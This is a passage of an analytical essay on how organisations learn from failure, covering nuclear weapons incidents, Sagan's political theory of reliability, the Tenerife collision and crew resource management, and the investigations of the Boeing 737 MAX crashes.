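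He drew nearly opposite expectations from normal accident theory. Leaders have other goals besides safety. Backups make a system harder to understand, can fail together, and encourage people to take more risks. Training cannot cover combinations of events that nobody has imagined. People who fear blame report errors badly, so the organisation has less to learn from.

The archives supported the pessimists most strongly on backups. The 1961 lines failed together, and in 1962 the Laredo radar itself produced a false warning. Sagan later gave another example in *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book about a missile accident. In 2007 a crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. Having extra checkers had made each of them less careful, and nobody checked because everyone assumed that someone else would. The bomber stood on runways for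 more than 24 hours without the guards who normally protect nuclear weapons.

Leaders cared about safety, but they also wanted weapons ready to fire. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force rushed new Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. No guards were available to move the launch equipment and codes from their separate store, so the crews put everything in the silo. According to Phillips, a single operator could then physically have launched an armed missile. Discipline and training did not prevent this, because the crews were doing what the crisis seemed to require.

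The evidence on learning is more mixed. The Air Force corrected the Titan II problem within a day or so, and Sagan acknowledged that the Moorestown radar had distinguished a friendly missile from a hostile one without any backup. A reliability researcher could reasonably count that as a success. The 28 October incident is harder to count as one, since a check of the data had confirmed the false warning and NORAD discovered the truth partly by waiting for an explosion that did not come. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better and that luck had played a large part in avoiding accidental war. But a close call that ends well is compatible with both theories, so his verdict depends on how close he thought each incident came to disaster.

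### Sagan's political theory

Complexity can explain why a satellite and a test tape confused a radar crew, but it cannot explain why the official report left the confusion out. In a 1994 article, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, Sagan argued that both schools had paid too little attention to conflicts of interest inside organisations. His argument can be set out in steps:

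1. An organisation that runs hazardous technology consists of units with interests of their own, such as budgets, independence and reputation. These only partly match the leaders' interest in safety.
2. Leaders and outsiders depend on the unit where a failure happened for most of what they know about it.
3. The unit expects blame or closer supervision if others find out, so it has a reason to withhold the failure or play it down.
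4. When a failure does become known, powerful groups have the most say over its official cause and the remedy, and they favour lessons that cost them little.
5. An organisation can learn from failure only if it hears about failures and can act on the lesson that the evidence supports.

Therefore, such organisations will learn less from failure than high reliability researchers expect, even if their leaders sincerely want safety.

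The conclusion follows if the premises hold often enough, which is an empirical question. The Falling Leaves records only partly support the claim about withholding. The radar crews recorded the false alarms in their own logs, but the alarms were missing from the reports other people read. So information can be lost as it moves up an organisation even when the people closest to the failure record it honestly. Phillips suspects that many other incidents remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. That is plausible but hard to check, since a well-hidden failure leaves little evidence.

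A 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas, is better evidence that rank affects which lessons an organisation draws. In his review of Schlosser, Sagan describes how a 21-year-old repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile, spraying fuel into the silo. The local commander planned to open the silo hatch to release the vapour, but senior officers at Strategic Air Command overruled him because they feared that an explosion would throw the warhead clear. Two mechanics went in instead. One of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan. A spark ignited the vapour and the missile exploded, throwing the warhead 200 yards, but it did not detonate. The secretary of the Air Force told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate". Livingston died of his injuries, and the Air Force blamed him for switching on the fan without orders, which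 his surviving colleague strongly disputed.

Yet the military eventually learned from Damascus and other accidents. It moved to solid fuel, less sensitive explosives and devices that stop a warhead from arming in a fire or a fall. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed these devices and persuaded senior Pentagon officials to adopt them, often over the objections of Air Force officers who worried about readiness. The change was slow, and weapons that did not meet a 1968 safety standard stayed on quick-reaction alert until 1990. The delay fits Sagan's theory, but the outcome also shows that power can work in favour of safety, because the engineers succeeded by finding allies who could overrule the Air Force.

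### The 1994 symposium

Sagan's article appeared in a symposium on his book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. Todd La Porte, who had founded the high reliability project at the University of California, Berkeley, titled his reply *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He and his colleague Gene Rochlin objected that they had never offered a theory that good management guarantees safety. They had asked how a few organisations fail so rarely, while Perrow asked why certain systems must eventually fail, so evidence for an answer to one question did not refute an answer to the other.

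Their earlier work supports them on this. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a reprint of a 1987 article, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) describe the idea that accidents in such systems are "normal" as well grounded in experience and theory. Schulman (2021), another member of the Berkeley group, writes that error remains possible in these organisations and that managing this possibility is part of what makes them reliable. So Sagan did overstate the contrast. But the reply also makes the research less reassuring, because if the researchers only describe what some safe organisations have in common, nobody can infer that an organisation which copies those features will be safe.

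Perrow welcomed Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory, because it added group interests and power to an argument mainly about the structure of systems. He distinguished accidents that would happen however hard people tried from the more common kind, in which the people in charge had not tried hard enough. He also thought elites did more for safety when they shared the danger, as they do on airliners but seldom beside chemical plants. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to a later comment by Perrow, reports that he still attributed some accidents to the misuse of bureaucratic power and others to the system itself, whatever its managers did.

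If most serious accidents happen because elites do not try hard enough, as Perrow concedes, then power explains more of them than complexity does. This concession also brings him closer to the reliability researchers, who had always said that leaders must prioritise safety.

### When rank gives way

The best evidence against a simple view of rank is the Berkeley group's own fieldwork. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority shifted on two US aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. In quiet periods, people followed rank and standard procedure. When aircraft were landing in quick succession, whoever had the relevant skill made the decisions, and officers deferred to experienced sailors well below them in rank. Even a very junior member of the deck crew could stop a landing if he saw something wrong. In certain emergencies,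 everyone switched to roles they had rehearsed in advance. People went back to following rank when the pressure eased.

Air traffic controllers behaved similarly. When one of them had too many aircraft to handle comfortably, colleagues and supervisors gathered round to watch for conflicts and make suggestions, while that controller stayed in charge of the traffic. These crews seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma between central control and local judgement by switching between the two.

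Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the crews worked in loosely coupled systems, unlike those Perrow had in mind, so their safety record supports him. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. Their point about goals matters more for Sagan's theory. The researchers who studied the carriers observed them in peacetime, when the main aim was to launch and land aircraft safely, bad weather was a good enough reason to stop, and few people on board had anything to gain by hiding a danger on deck.

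In war, speed and the wider mission compete with safety. Dulac and colleagues suspect that this makes carriers less reliable, but they found no accident statistics to compare, and one of their two examples, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, involved a cruiser rather than a carrier. So it remains uncertain whether authority would still pass to the most expert person when listening to that person would seriously set back the mission. At Damascus, headquarters kept the decision. The authority that shifted on the carriers was also limited in scope, in Dahl's sense. A sailor could stop one landing but had no say over whether the ship should be flying aircraft that night.

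### Rijpma's dead end

Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to break the deadlock between the two schools by asking how the practices that one recommended affected the conditions that worried the other. A backup, for example, may absorb a failure but also make the system harder to understand. He found that the theories sometimes conflicted and sometimes agreed, and he hoped that each could improve the other. He had lost much of this hope by his next article on the debate, *From Deadlock to Dead End* (2003).

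Almost any evidence could fit either normal accident theory or high reliability theory. If a complex system ran for years without an accident, Perrow's supporters could say that it was less tightly coupled than it looked or that its accident was still to come. If a highly reliable organisation had an accident, its admirers could say that it had stopped doing what made it reliable. Imprecise definitions made this easy. The reliability researcher Karlene Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that it is difficult to think of an organisation that would not qualify. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the core arguments had changed remarkably little and that critics were still complaining about imprecise concepts.

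Sagan's political theory is easier to test because researchers don't first have to decide how complex or tightly coupled a radar network is. Anyone with access to the archives can compare a unit's logs with the reports its superiors received, as Sagan did for Falling Leaves.

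## The Tenerife collision and training crews to challenge the captain

Even a junior sailor could stop a landing on the aircraft carriers that La Porte and Consolini studied, but juniors in airline cockpits have often found it much harder to stop a captain. On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport, on the Spanish island of Tenerife, and hit a Pan American (Pan Am) 747 that was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. Seconds before the impact, the KLM flight engineer had asked his captain whether the other aircraft was out of the way. Airlines, and later hospitals, have since taught juniors to press such questions harder. Researchers disagree about how much this training can achieve while seniors still control juniors' careers.

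### In the KLM cockpit

Both aircraft were bound for Las Palmas, on neighbouring Gran Canaria, but were diverted to Los Rodeos after a bomb exploded in the Las Palmas terminal and the airport closed. Diverted aircraft crowded the parking area at Los Rodeos and blocked the taxiway, so departing flights had to taxi along the runway. When Las Palmas reopened, the KLM aircraft was blocking the Pan Am aircraft. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, then took on 55,500 litres of fuel, probably to avoid a long wait to refuel at Las Palmas.

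Van Zanten also had a deadline. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that Dutch law had changed three months earlier. Until then, captains could extend their crew's working day at their own discretion. The new law set a rigid limit, and a captain who exceeded it risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. The limit was too complicated for crews to work out themselves. Van Zanten radioed KLM's office in Amsterdam, which told him there would probably be no problem if he took off by a certain time.

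Shortly before 5 p.m. the KLM aircraft taxied to the far end of the runway and turned round. The Pan Am aircraft followed, with instructions to leave the runway by the third exit. Low cloud had cut visibility from more than two kilometres to 300 metres in 12 minutes. The controllers could see neither aircraft, and the airport had no ground radar. The Pan Am crew passed the third exit and headed for the fourth, which was a much easier turn, according to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript of the recordings.

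At the end of the runway, the KLM co-pilot, Klaas Meurs, told van Zanten to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. Van Zanten said he knew and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. Meurs was still reading the route back when van Zanten released the brakes and said, "Let's go." Meurs ended his read-back with words that sounded like "we're now at takeoff".

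The controller thought this meant the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "Okay", and two seconds later told KLM to stand by for take-off. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and for three or four seconds the KLM crew heard a shrill noise over both messages. In the next exchange, which was clearer, the controller asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am agreed.

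Willem Schreuder, the KLM flight engineer, asked, "Is he not clear, then?" Van Zanten did not catch the question, so Schreuder repeated it, naming Pan American, and van Zanten answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Neither Schreuder nor Meurs objected again. The two aircraft collided about 12 seconds later, killing all 248 people on the KLM flight and 335 on the Pan American flight.

The Spanish investigators suggested that van Zanten's "great prestige" had perhaps made it difficult for Meurs and Schreuder to imagine that he could be so wrong. He was a senior KLM instructor and had recently examined Meurs for his qualification on the 747. This is the standard example of a steep authority gradient, but it is less clear why the two men deferred. They may have feared the consequences of contradicting a man with influence over their careers. Or they may have believed him, as the Spanish wording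 implies, and deferred without any fear. Both men died, so nobody could ask them. Meurs had not deferred completely, though. Half a minute before the brakes came off, he had corrected van Zanten, who accepted the correction.

The right remedy depends on whether a junior crew member fears the captain and needs protection, or trusts the captain too much and needs a habit of checking anyway.

### The Spanish report and the Dutch comments

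Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) attributed the "fundamental cause" entirely to van Zanten. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was on the runway, and told his flight engineer that the runway was clear. The report listed factors that might explain why such an experienced pilot did this, including the duty-time law, the shifting cloud and the overlapping radio calls. It also criticised the co-pilot's wording, the controller's "Okay" and Pan Am's missed exit. But it called the "Okay" irrelevant, because the KLM aircraft had started its take-off about six and a half seconds earlier, and the missed exit "not very relevant", because Pan Am had never claimed to be off the runway.

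In its own final report and comments, the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) accepted that KLM had taken off without clearance but stressed that the crew had been convinced they had it, after a misunderstanding in which they and the tower had both used ordinary terms. The Dutch statement of cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, adds that the early take-off, combined with other "coinciding circumstances", led to a collision because Pan Am had missed the correct intersection.

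The two accounts agree almost entirely on what happened but differ on which events to call causes, and each is more lenient towards its own country's people. According to an interview in Smithsonian Magazine, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States all tended to shift blame away from themselves in the months before the official report. The Dutch government, for instance, pointed to Pan Am's missed exit.

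The Dutch had a good point about the language. When the three countries' investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood from Meurs's words that the aircraft was taking off. The Spanish report also dismissed the "Okay" too quickly. It came early in the take-off, when the crew still had time to stop, and could have reassured them. But the Spanish report was right that nobody had given van Zanten permission to take off, and that he received a further warning from inside his cockpit. His sincere belief that he had clearance helps explain his decision, but he was still responsible for it.

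An analysis of power would also examine what constrained the captain. Van Zanten outranked everyone on the aircraft, but a law with criminal penalties had removed his discretion over the length of the working day, and he depended on an office in Amsterdam to tell him whether he was within the limit. Legislators meant the law to keep tired crews from flying, but the FAA concludes that in this case it had the opposite effect, because it made the captain preoccupied with his deadline.

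The Spanish report's three recommendations were exact compliance with clearances, standard language, and keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. None dealt with the duty-time law or with how a crew should challenge its captain. The FAA does draw a lesson about crews, but it attributes the captain's decision to continue partly to the engineer's "lack of insistence that the captain listen to him". That part is harsh on the engineer, Schreuder, who had asked twice. The same facts would support a lesson about captains who do not listen.

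### What the training teaches

Crew resource management is training in communication, leadership and decision-making for crews whose mistakes can be disastrous. In the United States it grew mainly out of another accident, in December 1978, when a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. His crew had mentioned the fuel but had not made him act. US accident investigators then recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive.

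In the courses, captains practise explaining their plans, inviting doubts and treating a challenge as useful information. Juniors practise watching the captain and saying clearly when something looks wrong. They also learn to escalate. In one common version, the junior gets the captain's attention, expresses concern, states the problem, proposes a solution and asks for agreement. Schreuder, who asked only a question, might have said, "Captain, I'm worried. Pan Am is still on the runway. We should stop. Do you agree?"

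Some organisations add a two-challenge rule, under which a junior who gets no adequate response to two challenges must take over or call in someone else. This rule probably would not have saved the KLM flight, because van Zanten did respond, and confidently. Twelve seconds is also very little time for escalating polite statements, so a crew in that position would need to go straight to "stop". An agreed script would still have helped by making challenges routine, so that a junior could make one without being sure that the captain was wrong or seeming to accuse him of incompetence.

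Hospitals borrowed the idea for operating theatres, where the surgeon's position is much like a captain's. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who had studied airline crews, was among those who argued for doing so. As Dekker and Nyce describe them, these programmes aim to make everyone in the theatre feel safe to question the surgeon, and to persuade surgeons to accept being questioned.

Aviation and surgery differ in ways that probably matter. At many airlines, pilots move up by length of service, so a co-pilot's promotion does not depend much on pleasing any one captain. A trainee surgeon may work for the same few seniors for years and need their support to get the next job.

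### Whether it works

In *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on their learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether the training had made anyone safer. Even a real effect on safety would be hard to detect in aviation, because airline accidents are rare and airlines were improving their aircraft, warning systems and procedures over the same years.

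Surgical deaths are common enough to measure whether team training reduces them. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their operating theatre staff with 34 that had not yet done so. The programme included training in speaking up, as well as briefings and debriefings around each operation. Annual deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 procedures in the trained hospitals, and from 15 to 14 in the others. This is encouraging, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The trained group started with a higher death rate and ended level with the rest, so part of its improvement may have been a return to the average. The briefings may also have helped more than the training in speaking up.

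A randomised experiment on training in speaking up alone was less encouraging. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, gave some practising anaesthetists a 50-minute workshop, then ran them and a control group through simulated operations that called for a challenge. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up. Asked what had held them back, participants commonly cited uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Both possible explanations for Schreuder's silence therefore appeared among experienced doctors. But a single workshop is a weak treatment, and the result does not rule out that repeating the training every year, as many airline crews do, would have an effect.

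Other research suggests that silence may not be the main problem. Chung and Fisher (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, describe a study by Noort and colleagues of cockpit voice recordings from 172 aviation accidents. Crew members had voiced safety concerns in all but two of them, and what happened next depended on how others responded. The Tenerife recording fits this pattern, since two concerns were voiced and only one was heeded. But the study covered only accidents, so it left out the presumably many flights on which somebody spoke up, the captain listened and the aircraft landed safely. The finding therefore doesn't show that speaking up is useless, but it does suggest that an airline should spend at least as much effort on teaching captains to listen as on teaching crews to speak up.

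Fear of a superior is only one reason for silence. Chung and Fisher also report a study by Bienefeld and Grote of why airline crew members keep quiet. Flight attendants, co-pilots and captains often worried about angering or embarrassing a colleague. Pursers, who run the cabin, worried more about delaying a flight and turning out to be wrong. One purser said that when it came down to business, all that counted was leaving on time. Assertiveness training would not change how that airline treats a purser who delays a flight over a concern that proves wrong.

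### Rank, national culture and just culture

Power distance measures how far people in a country accept inequality of power, including how reluctant they are to disagree with a superior. Some writers on aviation have used it to explain why crews from certain countries failed to challenge their captains. Tenerife fits this explanation poorly, because the KLM crew was Dutch and the Netherlands usually scores low on power distance.

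*Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020), the best large survey on the subject, covers people on the ground: 13,573 controllers, engineers, administrators and managers at 21 national air traffic providers. Managers viewed their organisation's safety culture more favourably than front-line staff did. Staff in countries with high power distance viewed it less favourably than staff elsewhere. The gap between managers and both controllers and administrative staff was also wider in those countries.

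The third result is the most useful here because it suggests that managers are most likely to misjudge their staff's views in places where staff are least likely to correct them. But a sample this large can pick up differences too small to matter in practice, and the survey measured opinions about safety, not accidents or how often staff challenged their superiors. Countries also differ in ways other than power distance, such as pay and staffing.

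Dekker and Nyce argue that training of this kind is unlikely to change who controls whom, even if it changes how people talk to one another. The junior surgeon in their example still needs her letters of recommendation. They accept that juniors have some power. Nurses, for example, sometimes threaten to report a doctor through the hospital's incident system if he will not do what they think is right for a patient. But this works around the hierarchy and carries its own risks for the nurse.

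Discipline raises the same difficulty. To encourage reporting, many hospitals and airlines have adopted a "just culture", under which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face consequences for recklessness. This seems fairer than punishing every error or excusing them all, but somebody has to decide which errors were honest. In hospitals that is usually a manager, who often uses a flow chart that sorts conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. Dekker and Nyce object that the chart makes the decision look neutral even though the person applying it and the person being judged each hold a rank.

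The hospital survey by Thaden and colleagues, in which physicians rated their hospital's just culture as fairer than nurses did, partly supports this objection. Nurses and non-clinical staff were unhappy with how their hospitals apportioned blame and felt they had no voice in it. Many staff also believed that punishment depended on who had made the error. These perceptions do not prove that managers treated nurses more harshly for the same mistake. To test that, researchers would have to compare disciplinary decisions for similar errors by nurses and doctors. But even a mistaken perception is enough to discourage reporting, because a nurse who expects to be blamed under the flow chart has good reason to keep an error to herself.

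One remedy is to give juniors a source of authority that their superiors do not control. Chung and Fisher interviewed British train drivers, who work alone and under pressure from their companies to avoid delays, but still challenge or override instructions they consider unsafe. Chung and Fisher attribute this to the drivers' expertise, since they know the track and the feel of the train in ways that distant managers do not. Their union, which represents 96 per cent of drivers and is one of the most powerful in the country, probably helps too. Britain's railways have been among the safest in the world since 2010, although track, signalling and regulation must account for much of that.

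Few trainee surgeons or co-pilots have a position as strong as this, or are likely to get one soon, which is the best argument for the training. Within months, a hospital can teach its theatre staff to brief each other and to challenge a surgeon, whereas changing how the profession awards jobs and references could take decades, and patients will have operations in the meantime. A trainee who uses words that everyone in the room has practised takes less of a risk than one who has to improvise, even if the surgeon still writes the reference. The evidence is good enough to justify the modest cost, especially for programmes that also train seniors. It does not justify treating the problem as solved once the course is over, or blaming a junior who raises a concern, as Schreuder did, but does not insist.

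## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and who decides the cause

The Spanish and Dutch investigators at Tenerife agreed on nearly every event but disagreed about which ones to call causes. In 1984, Perrow and Robert Gephart each published an explanation of how such disagreements get settled. Perrow claimed that inquiries stop at operator error because acting on other findings would cost more. Blaming an operator calls for little beyond what he called "soporific injunctions about better training". Gephart, who studied two environmental disasters, thought the outcome was more open. As Dekker and Nyce summarise him, government, industry and public critics each promote their own version of a disaster, and the one backed by the strongest interests and most resources generally wins.

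Perrow's view implies that pilots will get the blame when an expensive aircraft with a design fault crashes, while Gephart's implies that who gets blamed depends on who opposes the manufacturer. Boeing's 737 has been at the centre of two disputes over blame for crashes.

### The rudder accidents of the 1990s

In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 21 months and could not determine why. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132.

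Boeing's representatives argued that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal after something upset the aircraft. They compared this to drivers who panic and hit the accelerator instead of the brake, a comparison Dekker and Nyce call implausible. The NTSB's "party system" allowed Boeing to argue its theory from inside the investigation. The board has a small staff, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join investigations as parties. They contribute engineers and data and may propose findings, but they may not send lawyers or vote on the probable cause. The system gives the board expertise it could hardly get elsewhere, since few people understand a rudder valve as well as its designers. But it also lets a company with a great deal to lose help plan the tests and learn the results early.

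The pilots' union was also a party, and it argued that the rudder had failed. In 1999 the NTSB largely agreed, concluding that a valve in the rudder's power-control unit had most likely jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. It later gave the same explanation for the Colorado Springs crash. The fix was very expensive, and according to Dekker and Nyce, this sort of crash never happened again.

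Dekker and Nyce use the case to show powerful interests protecting themselves, but it shows only that Boeing tried to. The board rejected the explanation that would have cost Boeing less, which counts against a strong version of Perrow's claim. But the board took four and a half years after the Pittsburgh crash to reach its verdict, and 737s kept flying with the old valve throughout. A manufacturer may still benefit from such a delay even if it can't choose the verdict.

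### What MCAS did and what pilots knew

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft from 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. Two sensors on the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, and MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down for up to nine seconds. Pilots could trim the nose back up with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after they stopped.

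Boeing based this design on the assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that a crew would respond to an unwanted push within three seconds. It therefore classed such a failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and allowed the function to rely on a single sensor. Indonesian investigators later found both the assumption and the classification wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also found that Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. This resembles the fault form at the paper mill. Once Boeing had recorded the failure as "major", the usual procedures required no second sensor, so nobody had to order an engineer to leave it out.

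Commercial interests affected what pilots learned. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX after a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. The head of Indonesia's investigation committee pointed out in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

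On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor that set off MCAS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The night before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but did not report everything that happened.

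Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. Just after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain pulled back with a force of about 90 pounds.

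After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the first officer twice suggested cutting out the electric trim, and the captain agreed. Boeing had sent airlines this procedure after the Lion Air crash, and it did stop MCAS. But the crew then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the first officer could not make it work. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying above its maximum speed. About two and a half minutes after cutting out the electric trim, the crew evidently switched it back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within about half a minute. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

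### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. These authorised representatives owe the FAA independent judgement, but the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotion. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The lead administrator was a Boeing vice-president.

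There is a reasonable case for delegation. Company engineers know the aircraft best, much of the work is routine, and the FAA had delegated some of it for decades while flying became much safer. It is less clear how well delegation works when a representative finds something that would delay the programme.

The most detailed evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. They obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

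Boeing's handling of two early warnings is more telling. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this, but Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds remained in place. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change. As with Challenger, somebody had asked the right question, so advice to speak up would have added little.

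The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also heard from FAA specialists whose managers had overruled them at Boeing's request. It called the FAA's relationship with Boeing "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Vaughan had similarly found that NASA's managers followed their rules.

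The committee also had interests, and only its Democratic staff wrote the report. The report's summary of what went wrong names Boeing's engineers, Boeing's management and the FAA, but not Congress, which had repeatedly encouraged delegation, most recently in a law signed less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash. That law came too late to affect the MAX, but earlier laws could have. The omission does not weaken the findings on Boeing, which rest largely on the company's own documents.

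Perrow's claim best fits the months between the crashes. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and relied on pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure. Boeing's first bulletin to pilots described the symptoms but didn't name MCAS, which Boeing identified in a message to airlines a few days later. Nobody had formally found the Lion Air pilots responsible, but the temporary remedy was an instruction to pilots, which was far cheaper than grounding the fleet. After the second crash, regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries.

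### The Indonesian and Ethiopian reports

Indonesia's investigating committee published its final report on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2019. The report made 89 findings and named no single cause, according to Bellamy (2019), and it faulted the sensor, the pilots' reporting and training, the design of MCAS and the FAA's oversight of certification. It also listed nine contributing factors, which the committee defined as events or conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe (Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The committee's chair, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that removing any one of the nine might have prevented the crash (Antara's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*).

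Ethiopia's report came out in December 2022, nearly four years after the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces its finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The report also lists ten contributing factors, all of which concern MCAS or Boeing. Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max crash* (2022) reported that the head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough.

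The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, had both taken part in the investigation, and both objected to the report. The BEA (2023) accepted the report's findings on MCAS but complained that Ethiopia had not properly analysed the crew's performance or attached the BEA's final comments, as it had asked. Ethiopia had also left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which it called an "unusual step".

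In its comments, France's BEA pointed out that pilots should disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle when the control column shakes. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the crew never reduced thrust, even after the overspeed warning. The captain also used too little electric trim after the first MCAS push. The first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed. The BEA also criticised Ethiopian Airlines for telling its pilots about MCAS only through a document system that could not show whether they had read and understood the information.

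In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB went further and maintained that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

The Ethiopian investigators discuss the pilots' actions at length and concede that trying to engage the autopilot was inconsistent with procedure. They suggest that the captain may have expected the autopilot to fix the fault, because Boeing's bulletin could be read as saying that it arose only in manual flight. The false sensor reading had also kept the automatic throttle from reducing power, without any warning to the crew, and Boeing had declined to answer a question from the airline that might have clarified the procedure. These are good explanations of why competent pilots might have acted as they did, but the pilots' actions could still have contributed to the accident.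 Under the Indonesian definition, the list of contributing factors should include the unreduced thrust and the limited use of trim, as well as the single sensor and the missing training.

The NTSB's claim that the crew could have recovered also doesn't show that pilots would recover, and the three-second assumption was about what pilots would do. A crew that diagnosed the problem promptly amid a shaking column, contradictory speed readings and a ground-proximity alarm could well have recovered, but only one of the three crews that met the fault on a passenger flight landed safely. The Ethiopian crew had the bulletin, identified the right procedure and still lost the aircraft. That is strong evidence that Boeing needed to change the software, whatever the airline did about training.

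### Interest or evidence

Every investigating body had some reason to prefer one answer. The Ethiopian bureau is responsible to the transport ministry, and its report names state-owned Ethiopian Airlines as a technical adviser. Boeing and the FAA advised the American side, much as Boeing would have as a party to a US investigation. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

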